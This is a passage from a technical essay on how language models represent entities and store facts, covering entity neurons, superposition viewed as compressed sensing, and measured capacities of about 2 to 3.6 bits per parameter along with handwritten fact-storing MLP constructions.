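Later work supports the idea of a multi-token embedding. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can reproduce a full name from one internal vector without any context. Three models, including the larger Pythia 6.9B, did so exactly for up to 65% of the names in the test set. Success depended mainly on a name's frequency rather than its number of tokens. Pure hashing would not favour frequent names, so this result agrees with the difference between known and unknown names in Pythia 2.8B. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some aspects of how models merge tokens can be seen in the weights without running the model.

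Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport through an 18-layer model with a type of transcoder. One path led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another led from Jordan to basketball, much as Chughtai and colleagues had found. At the token "Jordan", a feature in layer 1 already responded to the full name "Michael Jordan", while other features responded to "Michael", to other celebrities or to Jordan along with unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a complex set of mechanisms, in agreement with the 2023 study. The early feature for the full name looks like one-step recognition, but the transcoder only approximates the model, which may spread the same work over many neurons.

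The strongest challenge to the 2023 account comes from a search for individual neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently when a prompt mentions a particular person, place or other entity. They tested seven models with 200 well-known entities and chose the best candidate neuron for each entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, they searched all 28 layers, and 99% of the candidates were in the first six.

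To test Barack Obama's neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The researchers then replaced names in questions with "X", gave "X" an average entity's vector and activated a single entity's neuron. For the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong entity's neuron. The 63.3% may be too high because they chose the best activation strength for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from its average.

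If one neuron gives access to many facts about Obama, different facts about Jordan should not depend on such different neurons. But the two studies are not directly comparable. The Pythia test replaced neurons' activations with their averages, a much milder intervention than reversing and tripling an activation. It also began at layer 2, whereas many of Qwen's entity cells are in layer 1. Yona and colleagues suggest that an entity cell is an access point and that the facts are spread over later circuits. This would fit an early stage that identifies the name and a later one that looks up its attributes.

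An entity cell is not much like a hash code, though. The same neuron responds to most misspellings of Obama's name, whereas a hash function would give each spelling an unrelated code. Some neurons also fail to separate names that share their last word. In the list that Yona and colleagues published, Madrid has the same neuron as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy has the same one as Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond mainly to the last word. Many of the other entities, such as Paris and Canada, have one-word names, so the model doesn't have to combine a first name with a last name, as it does for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. In the Llama, Mistral and OLMo models, the search also found candidate neurons in early layers, but changing them affected recall less strongly and less reliably than in Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

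## Superposition as compressed sensing

Pythia 2.8B represents Michael Jordan's sport in a vector with 2,560 entries, and the same entries have to represent different features of other people. Few of these features matter in any one text, so compressed sensing is a natural candidate for explaining superposition. Elhage and colleagues compared superposition with compressed sensing in a network small enough to inspect completely.

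### What the toy model learned

The network compresses the values x of n features into m numbers, then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, and b adds an offset to each result. In the training data, each feature is 0 most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

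Elhage and colleagues compared this network with one that has no ReLU. Each network had five dimensions in which to store 20 features, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, starting with less important ones, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At high sparsity, even the most important features shared their dimensions with others.

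The loss explains the difference. For a linear network, it is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear network, storing more than m features never reduces the total.

When only one feature is active, a ReLU and a negative offset remove much of the interference between features, as in the pentagon of five features, though the offset also shrinks the active feature's value. Inputs with more than one active feature are rare if features are sparse enough. If each of 20 features is independently active 10% of the time, 61% of inputs contain at least two active features. At 1%, fewer than 2% do.

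In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an even smaller case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both features are active. In that case h is 0 and both appear to be absent.

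The survey measures accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variation that a decoder reproduces. For the ReLU decoder it is

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.89 when each feature is active 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is active 1% of the time. The best linear decoder has an R² of exactly 1/2 at any level of sparsity, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. A researcher who tested this network with a linear probe would conclude that it had half lost both features, although a single ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

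### Differences from compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues list four differences between their toy model and compressed sensing:

- Compressed sensing recovers the features by solving an optimisation problem, but the toy model has only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.
- Compressed sensing limits the number of nonzero entries, while the toy model fixes the probability that each entry is nonzero. With many features, the two are closely related.
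- Compressed sensing requires a measurement matrix that keeps sparse vectors distinguishable. The toy model learns its matrix and often ignores some features to make others easier to recover.
- The toy model's features differ in importance, so it may recover some accurately and others not at all.

The first difference makes compressed sensing useful as an upper limit. If no decoder can recover the features from fewer than about k log(n/k) numbers, a network layer can't either. Elhage and colleagues prove a version of this by turning the toy model into a compressed sensing algorithm. They run the model, keep its k largest outputs, and adjust those values to fit the compressed vector exactly. The proof assumes that the model recovers every sparse input with a small error, and that W has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it approximately preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

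At first sight, the limit allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features also increases the number that are active at once. Replacing k with pn gives

m ≥ constant × n · p · ln(1/p)

so the number of features can grow only in proportion to m. Leaving out the constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 1,100 if each is active 0.01% of the time. A space may have room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles, but a network can't use them all unless the features become rarer as their number grows.

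### The width each readout needs

Suppose a layer must represent n = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active at a time. Recovering them by sparse optimisation takes about k ln(n/k) dimensions, or 900, times a constant. A single linear map needs far more if it must work for every combination of 100 features. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues that the width must grow almost as fast as k² to keep the error in every feature below a fixed limit. Ignoring constants, the formulas from Garg and colleagues give a sufficient width of about 140,000 dimensions and a minimum of about 20,000. They proved the minimum only when k is at most on the order of ln n, which is about 14 here, so applying it to 100 active features is an extrapolation.

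Much of this overhead comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features. Among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, two directions typically have a dot product of about 0.01, positive or negative. If 100 features are active at strength 1, the readout for an absent feature is the sum of its overlaps with those 100. The signs are random, so the overlaps mostly cancel and leave about 0.1. If the readout counts a feature as active above 0.5, it will produce about one false positive across the million features every three or four inputs. But in some combinations, all 100 active features overlap positively with the absent one. Even if each overlap is only 0.01, they add up to 1, and the absent feature looks fully active.

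In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved two results about the toy model's readout, which has to identify which features are active when each feature is either 0 or 1. With suitable directions for n features in m dimensions, the readout succeeds on most random combinations of up to about m/ln n active features. It can succeed on every combination only if the number of active features is at most on the order of √m.

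The overlaps between feature directions also give an exact test for the worst case. If all directions have length 1, add a feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps. The readout works for every combination of up to k features exactly when this total is below 1 for every feature. This is because the offset must keep an inactive feature off when k others raise its score, but let an active feature register when k − 1 others lower its score. For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the total is 0.31 for k = 1, which passes. For k = 2 it is 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43, so some pairs cause errors.

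| Readout | What it recovers | Width for a million features, 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every value, for every combination | About 900 |
| Dot products, offset and ReLU | Which features are active, for most random combinations | About 1,400 |
| Dot products, offset and ReLU | Which features are active, for every combination | About 38,000 |
| One linear map | Every value within a fixed error, for every combination | Between 20,000 and 140,000 |

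The 38,000 comes from Ivanitskiy and colleagues' formula for directions whose overlaps all have the same size, assuming such a set exists for these numbers. The other figures in the table leave out their constants. The example with 10,000 dimensions suggests that the constant for random combinations is about seven.

For a vector as long as Pythia's, with 2,560 dimensions, the same estimate can be made with a million random directions and a threshold of 0.5. It gives about one false feature per five inputs when 25 features are active, and about 5,700 per input when 100 are active. Sparse optimisation might still recover all 100, since 2,560 is almost three times k ln(N/k), which is about 900 for k = 100 active features out of N = 1,000,000. The number of features such a vector can carry therefore depends on the decoder.

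### Are the assumptions true of trained networks?

Both compressed sensing and the toy model assume that activations are a sum of feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an image network. The sum of the network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball resembled its vector for a picture of both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten examples, the network's vectors added up in this way but the pixels did not. This supports the assumption for objects in a scene, but the sample is small. Shi and colleagues also cite studies of language models in which some quantities follow a curve or need several dimensions, so one direction per feature is only an approximation.

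The standard theorems use random directions, whereas a network learns its own. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained one matrix to compress artificial sparse features and another to recover them, keeping only the k largest outputs. Recovery was almost perfect when the number of dimensions was above k ln(n/k), and worse below it. A trained decoder with one matrix multiplication can therefore come close to what the theory guarantees for sparse optimisation. However, this decoder had the advantages of being given the number of active features and being judged on its average performance on artificial data.

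Learned directions can also fail where random ones would be safe. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. This is the most even spread possible, and the toy model often learns it. Yet a dark red with red at 1/3 has the same vector as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3, because equal amounts of all three cancel. No decoder can distinguish the two. If at most two of the colours may be present, every vector has only one interpretation. To apply a sparse-recovery theorem to a real network, one would therefore have to check that the network gives different vectors to the combinations that actually occur.

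Correlations between features also affect how networks arrange them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always appeared together and on features that never did. The networks put features that never appeared together in opposite directions, where the overlap does no harm. They put features that appeared together at right angles when there was room, to avoid interference, and side by side when there was not. As these features became less sparse, each pair merged into one direction that represented their sum, and the difference between them was lost.

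Overlap is useful when features that often occur together have similar directions. Suppose "basketball" and "Chicago Bulls" usually appear together and their directions have a dot product of 0.3. When both are present at strength 1, the readout for "basketball" is 1.3, so the overlap strengthens a correct signal. If "Chicago Bulls" appears alone, the readout for "basketball" is 0.3, which is wrong but a reasonable guess. Prieto and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found that correlated features can improve each other's reconstruction this way. When dimensions were scarce, or when training penalised large weights, features in their models formed clusters and rings similar to those researchers have found in language models.

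Gibson also found that, in the network that computes a union of tokens, overlap within an input can help. The estimate for random combinations ignores this effect because it treats every overlap as noise with a random sign. It may therefore be too pessimistic for features that support each other and too optimistic for groups that push the same absent feature upwards.

Transformer layers don't solve an optimisation problem over a million features, and they may not need to. Compressed sensing aims to recover the whole list of features, while a later layer needs only the ones it uses. An attention head that passes on Jordan's sport doesn't have to recover his shirt number, or even the exact strength of "basketball" if it only has to raise the right answer above the others. This makes the one-step readout more plausible, but it also means that the theorems about exact recovery cover a harder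 problem than the one the network has to solve.

A researcher who studies the network also has to find the feature directions. The network doesn't need this step, because training adjusts its later layers along with its earlier ones. Researchers often estimate the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that these directions are the right ones. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

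Two networks can represent identical features and still have dissimilar activations. Liu and colleagues calculate that, if the feature directions are random and independent, common measures of similarity between the two networks' activations fall to about m/n, or about 0.1 for 10,000 shared features in 1,000 dimensions. Similarity rose when they compared the recovered features instead, as compressed sensing predicts if the activations preserved the information about those features. In pretrained vision and language models, they also found more similarity between features from sparse autoencoders than between raw activations. This is consistent with superposition, although the true features of those models are unknown.

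### Computing with compressed features

Recovering a feature is easier than computing a new one from it. Three studies with the same senior author tested whether small networks can be trained to compute more functions than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues describe all three.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 separate features. The obvious solution gives each of 50 features its own neuron and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

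Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The original network sent its features through a fixed random matrix and added its input to its output. The directions in that matrix overlapped, so the task was equivalent to producing

ReLU(f) + Mf

where f is the list of features and M mixes a little of each feature into the others. The network could lower its loss by fitting this linear mixture without computing any additional ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network first trained with the mixture. Their curves come from single runs, and they have not fully explained what the original network does.

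Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixture and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the others, but with the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 with similar accuracy. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1/2 under squared error and as much as 16 of them under the fourth power, so the fourth power penalizes dropping a feature much more heavily relative to small errors.

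In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. To test this code, the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried, but the outputs were too small, averaging about 81% of the correct slope.

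Training can therefore find a shared code for computation, but in this task it did so only under a loss that penalises large errors heavily. Language models train on a different loss, the negative log probability of the next token, and these results do not show whether that loss also favours shared codes.

Being able to read a feature from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point to a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random layer makes every "A and B" combination of its inputs approximately readable, with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. A probe could therefore find "Michael and Jordan" in a layer that never learned anything about Michael Jordan. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did with their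 code and Google DeepMind did with Pythia's baseball neuron.

### Active features and stored facts

These studies concern activations, and applying compressed sensing to facts in the weights requires an inference beyond their results. The theory depends on k, which for activations is the number of features active on the current input. If 100 features were active at a time, doubling the total number of features, n, from one million to two million would raise k ln(n/k) by only 69 dimensions. The inactive features are multiplied by zero and add nothing to the vector.

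Stored facts are never multiplied by zero in this way, because all of them stay in the same weights whatever the question. A list with one entry for each stored fact therefore has no zeros, and compressed sensing gives no way to recover such a list from fewer numbers than it has entries.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it represents one item at a time. If it must represent all its items at once, it can avoid interference only by giving them separate directions. An activation vector usually represents only a few items at a time, but the weights must store all of them at once.

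One could make the list of facts sparse by including every possible fact, true or false. For a million subjects and 1,000 possible answers, the list has a billion entries (n), of which a million are nonzero (k). Then k ln(n/k) is about 6.9 million numbers, or about seven for each true fact, and doubling the number of subjects doubles this figure. Compressed sensing therefore uses far fewer numbers than writing out the billion entries, but no fewer than listing only the true facts.

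Queries to a language model are sparse, because each question is about one subject and only the answer to that question has to be right. In compressed sensing terms, a query is a list with one entry per stored fact, where the entry for the fact in question is 1 and all others are 0. The number of nonzero entries, k, is therefore 1, and for n = 1 million facts, k ln(n/k) is only about 14. A key vector of moderate length can therefore single out one fact among a million.

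This explains how the model can specify which fact to retrieve, but the answer still has to come from the weights. If activation vectors have 1,000 numbers and one of 10,000 features is active, the vector is exactly that feature's direction, and the other 9,999 contribute nothing. But if an outer-product memory stores 10,000 facts using vectors of the same size, a single key retrieves the right value plus interference from all the other facts. This interference has about ten times the squared length of the right value, because it depends on the number of facts stored, even when the query contains only one item.

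A network could remove the interference by giving each fact its own neuron and using a ReLU to zero all but the matching one, but this doesn't explain how networks store more facts than they have neurons. When several facts share a neuron, a query activates neurons that are also used for other facts, and their values mix again.

A network has to store all its facts, even if each query involves only a few of them. If each of a million facts has one of 1,000 equally likely answers, the weights must already hold about 10 million bits for the network to answer any question it might receive. A sparse query reduces how much the network has to read out at one time, which is why the best match can still be correct despite a great deal of interference.

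Compressed sensing is therefore a reasonable model of what happens after a fact is retrieved. In Pythia, "basketball" joins the other active features in the vector at Jordan's name, and later attention heads read it from there. Compressed sensing doesn't explain how the weights of the MLP layers produce "basketball" from his name.

An experiment could separate load on the activations from load on the weights. A prompt that mentions 50 athletes may make more features active at once, but it adds no facts to the weights. Training the model on ten million more facts stores more in the weights, though a short question about Jordan need not activate any more features than before. If the model failed to recall Jordan's sport only in the crowded prompt, the bottleneck would likely be the activations. If it failed on the short question after the additional training, the fact would have been lost from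 the weights.

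## How many facts fit in the weights

Ten million extra facts would displace the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball only if the weights didn't have room for them all. Researchers measure this capacity by training language models on random data, because they know exactly how many bits of information it contains.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program picks the sentences from a set of templates and draws the values at random from 67,200 dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. With a choice of two pronouns, this comes to 47.6 bits per person. If the data covers 10 million people and there are 160 million possible names, one name in 16 is used,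 and recording which ones takes about 4 more bits per person.

The experiment measured how much a model had learned by how well it predicted the names and values, ignoring the filler words around them. A formula converts those predictions into the minimum number of bits the weights must be storing. For a model that has perfectly learned the facts about all 10 million people, that minimum is about 516 million bits.

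The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and were trained on each fact 1,000 times. The best stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, none stored more than 2.3, and depth and width made little difference to capacity. Whenever the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. By that rule, 287 million parameters are enough for the 10 million people, or about 29 per person. With some further training, the models could also answer direct questions, such as when someone was born.

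Less favourable conditions lowered the figure:

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Same, weights rounded to 8 bits afterwards | 2 |
| Same, weights rounded to 4 bits afterwards | 0.7 |
| Same, in a model with 32 "experts", only a few of which run at a time | About 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven tokens of junk text for each useful one | About 0.05 |

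The junk text reduced capacity by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of two when every useful passage began with a special marker. Facts in real training data vary widely in how often they appear, so a real model probably stores less than 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

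Allen-Zhu and Li also removed every MLP layer from some models. This did not change capacity after 1,000 exposures, but it cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. Attention layers can therefore store facts too. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a one-layer transformer, where the matrices that produce an attention head's output can work as an outer-product memory. Pythia 2.8B looks up sports in its MLP layers, but other models could divide the work between MLP and attention layers differently.

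### 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token is one of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits, and a string carries 704. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/32, a code based on its predictions needs 5 bits for that token, and the weights must supply the other 6. Adding up the bits supplied by the weights over all the strings gives the total that the model has stored.

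The total information stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights. Using 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The levelling off also shows how errors grow with load. Once a model is full, adding strings doesn't change the total number of bits it stores, so it stores fewer bits of the average string. With twice as much data as it can hold, it stores about half of the average string's bits. The largest data sets had not reached the plateau when training stopped, but Morris and colleagues expect that they would have with more training. The hashing devices all behave differently, since a retrieval structure has no valid table beyond its threshold and an overfilled Bloom filter eventually accepts everything.

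*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines the two measurements into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the two count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, though their models also had to learn the sentences around them. When each person had one fixed biography instead of constantly reworded ones, the capacity for facts fell slightly because the models used some of their capacity to memorise the wording. Morris and colleagues count every token. Their models could also use the exact preceding text as a cue, whereas a model trained on biographies has to recall a birth date from a name in any sentence.

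The string models were also trained on each example more times. A model with 6.9 million parameters can hold about 36,000 strings, and training on a data set of that size repeats each string about 57,000 times. Neither paper measures how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

Some of the 3.6 bits may also be of little use. A model that gives every right token a probability of 1/32 has stored 384 of a string's 704 bits, yet has practically no chance of reproducing the string. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 1.8 bits, models still recall almost everything, so that figure is a better guide to how many facts a model can recall.

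On real text, Morris and colleagues count a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model predicts it better than a reference model does. A fact that the reference model also predicts well, such as the capital of France, hardly counts as memorised.

### Recognising a statement and naming an answer

The number of facts that fit in a given number of bits depends on whether the memory must recognise statements or answer questions. A filter that recognises stored statements with a 1% false positive rate needs at least 6.6 bits per statement, or 9.6 if it is a Bloom filter. A retrieval structure that returns one of 1,000 equally likely answers needs log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, per fact.

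The two storage requirements look similar, but a filter with a 1% false positive rate can't single out the answer to a question. To find an athlete's team among 1,000 candidates, a program would have to test each one, and about ten wrong teams would pass along with the right one. If a wrong team may pass in only one question out of 100, the false positive rate must be 1 in 100,000. That takes at least 16.6 bits per fact, which is 6.6 more than retrieval needs, and a Bloom filter takes 24. With the extra bits, the filter can usually reject all 1,000 candidates when it has no stored answer.

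A language model works more like the retrieval structure. It scores all possible next tokens together and normally picks one of the highest-scoring, so it produces some answer even for a name it has never seen.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the same conclusion. They varied the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000, and capacity remained about 2 bits per parameter. Naming one of 10 values takes 3.3 bits and naming one of 10,000 takes 13.3, so a fact with 10,000 possible values used roughly four times as many parameters as a fact with 10. For a filter that tests every candidate to the same 1% standard, the minimum would only double, from 10 bits to 20.

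For a million facts with 1,000 possible answers each, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Memory |
|---|---|
| Any retrieval scheme, at minimum | 10 million bits |
| Retrieval structure with three cells per key | 11 million bits |
| Filter that tests every candidate, at minimum | 17 million bits |
| The same with a Bloom filter | 24 million bits |
| Language model at 2 bits per parameter, 8-bit weights | 40 million bits |
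| Language model at 2 bits per parameter, 16-bit weights | 80 million bits |

Trained networks therefore use four to eight times the minimum memory. Even the one-bit switches of the 1969 matrix, which hold at most 0.69 bits each, use memory more efficiently. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits doesn't help, because the model would then need 14 million weights, or 57 million bits. The comparison is a little unfair because the language model's weights also have to process the question.

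### Limits from theory

The 10 million bits in the first row come from a counting argument. A million questions, each with 1,000 possible answers, have 1,000 to the power of 1,000,000 possible combinations of answers, and the weights must specify one of them.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* uses the same kind of argument for its lower bounds. A list that matches a million people with their passport numbers takes about 18.5 million bits. A layer of 3,000 neurons could have room for it, at about 2 bits for each of its 9 million weights, but a layer of 300 neurons could not, because each of its 90,000 weights would have to hold more than 200 bits.

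The bound applies to any architecture, and a version of it covers networks that make some errors. The paper contrasts computing features with only representing them in activations. If only a few of m features are active at a time, representing all m can take as few as log m neurons. But n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, because computing them requires information in the weights.

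Nichani and colleagues trained small memories to return each input unchanged with at least 99% accuracy, and the memories' capacity grew as fast as the counting argument allows. They also proved that a rounded version of their outer-product matrix works with few bits per weight. The low bit count matters because some other constructions use fewer parameters only by storing more bits in each one. Such a network can memorise N labels with about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits.

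For a single neuron that answers yes or no, Thomas Cover worked out an exact limit in 1965, and Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit by a different route in 1988. Suppose the neuron has d weights and says yes when its weighted sum is positive. For N inputs in general position, the number of ways it can sort them into yes and no is

2 × Σ_(i=0)^(d−1) C(N−1, i)

where C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N−1. With two weights and four inputs, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The share is exactly half whenever N is 2d, and for large d it changes abruptly around that point. A neuron with 1,000 weights can learn almost any random labels for 1,800 inputs but almost never for 2,200. It therefore stores up to two random labels, or 2 bits, per weight.

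A retrieval structure has a similar threshold, a little below one key per cell. Each key imposes an equation on the cells, which is harder to satisfy than the inequality a label imposes on the neuron's weights. Cover's limit of 2 bits per weight applies to a single neuron, and the models trained on random strings stored well over 2 bits per parameter, so his limit is probably not the reason Allen-Zhu and Li also found 2 bits.

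Attention also has a limit on how many pairs of tokens it can connect. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied the weights that determine which token attends to which. In small experiments, accuracy rose sharply once the total number of dimensions in the heads' keys passed a threshold, which grew with the number of connections to store. Dividing the same total among more heads could raise capacity, because fewer connections interfered with one another in each head.

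### Writing facts into the weights

Anyone who fully understood how a network stores facts could write down its weights without training it. Several researchers have tried to do this, and the number of facts their networks hold shows how much of the mechanism they have understood.

One attempt concerns a layer of ReLU neurons that has to give the right label for each of many pairs of tokens, where the labels are random. The recipe has three steps:

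1. Give each label its own set of neurons. A neuron can serve several labels, but any two labels should share as few neurons as possible.
2. Choose the input weights so that each fact leaves all of its label's neurons silent, while as many other neurons as possible fire.
3. Connect each label to its neurons with negative output weights. The right label then scores 0, and a wrong label scores less than 0 if any of its neurons fires.

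In the second step, the researchers list the facts that must leave a given neuron silent. They give the most common tokens in the list a weight of −1. If neither token of a listed fact has a weight of −1, both get 0. All other tokens get +1.

Suppose the label "basketball" uses two neurons, A and B, which must stay silent for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Neuron A is also used by another label that includes several other Michaels, so its weights are −1 for "Michael", 0 for "Tim" and "Duncan", and +1 for "Jordan". Neuron B is also used by another label that includes several other Tims, so its weights are −1 for "Tim", 0 for "Michael" and "Jordan", and +1 for "Duncan".

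| Input | Sum at A | Sum at B | Score for "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 |

One neuron can't separate the two players from both mixtures of their names, but here each neuron catches the mixture that the other misses.

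The design works like one Bloom filter per label, with silent neurons in place of bits set to 1. The right label always passes, so the only errors are false positives, which occur when all the neurons of a wrong label happen to be silent. The network answers a question by testing every label, which is the less efficient method in the comparison above.

When 90% of the answers had to be right, trained networks held about 9.7 times as many facts as these networks, though capacity grew with size almost as fast in these networks as in trained ones. When every answer had to be right, the gap was about 27-fold in one comparison, and it widened as the networks grew. Keeping the handwritten input weights and training only the output weights reduced the gap to about 3.5-fold in both cases. The trained networks seem to mark facts with active neurons instead of silent ones, so the recipe probably doesn't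 describe how they store facts.

In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues start from a literal lookup table. In the simplest version, each key is a vector with +1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. A ReLU removes the −1, so only neuron i responds. That neuron reads the number stored in row i and column j of a weight matrix. With 1,000 positions there are 999,000 possible keys, and each has its own weight.

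For less tidy keys, the Stanford group replaces this selection with random weights, so many neurons respond to each key and the output mixes many stored numbers. The group then solves a set of linear equations, one per key, to find weights that give every key the right output. A Bloomier filter is built the same way, but with bits instead of real numbers.

That procedure gives one number per key. To pick one of V answers, the network produces a code of about log V numbers, and a random matrix expands the code into a vector that matches the right answer's vector better than any other answer's. If the answer vectors are evenly spread, the number of parameters grows no faster than the counting argument requires. But the weights need more precision as facts are added, so the total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a logarithmic factor. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues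 report that the capacity of networks built this way grows with size as it does in trained networks, and that tightly packed answer vectors lower capacity in both.

A simpler construction followed in July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, return to the outer-product memory, which they call Hebbian, but transform the keys first:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

A and G are random matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. B is the sum of outer products between the answers and the transformed keys. The transformation approximately squares the overlap between keys, so if the keys for Jordan and Ruth overlap by 0.3, the readout for Jordan contains about 0.09 times "baseball" instead of 0.3.

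*MLPs are Hebbians* calculates the margin, which is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. For F facts with random keys and answers, m neurons and vectors of d numbers, it is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The lead is therefore safe as long as F log F is small enough compared with md. Clusters of similar keys or answers reduce it. In a transformer, a bare lead is not enough, because attention passes on a slightly inaccurate key.

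Garcia and colleagues report that their networks need 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained networks to store the same number of facts. Inside a transformer, a version that fits B to the data by least squares needs at most about three times as many. *MLPs are Hebbians* also proves that almost any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations between neurons. Because this result applies to almost any MLP, it can be used to analyse trained networks, but it doesn't show how a particular network organises its facts.

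### Facts stored with the names

These constructions take the vectors for names as given. A network can also learn those vectors and store the facts in them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider N subjects with R relations each, such as birthplace and occupation. They give each subject a vector made of R blocks, one for each answer. A small MLP uses the relation in the question to pick out the right block. The vectors need 6R log N + 1 entries, which is 1,201 for a million subjects and ten relations if the logarithm is to base 2. The MLP's width also grows only with R log N, even though this example has 10 million facts.

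Small trained transformers learned similar solutions. The vector length they needed grew as R log N, and each subject's vector was roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes. In one test, the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors for an entirely different set of facts. The network answered correctly without retraining, so its MLP must have learned how to select an answer rather than the answers themselves.

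This arrangement reduces the width the model needs, but not the memory. In the example, the subject vectors have 1.2 billion entries, or 120 per fact, although 20 bits are enough to name one of a million answers. Ravfogel and colleagues drew the facts at random, so the counting argument applies in full. Language models have no ready-made vector for a name of several tokens, so the weights of the early layers that build one would have to hold the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that real models may form such vectors in their middle layers, which would fit what Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia.

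A model needs more capacity to answer chained questions in a single pass. For "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", it needs either a wide MLP that looks up one step after another or vectors that already contain the answers to all R² two-step questions. It needs neither if it can write out the intermediate answer first.

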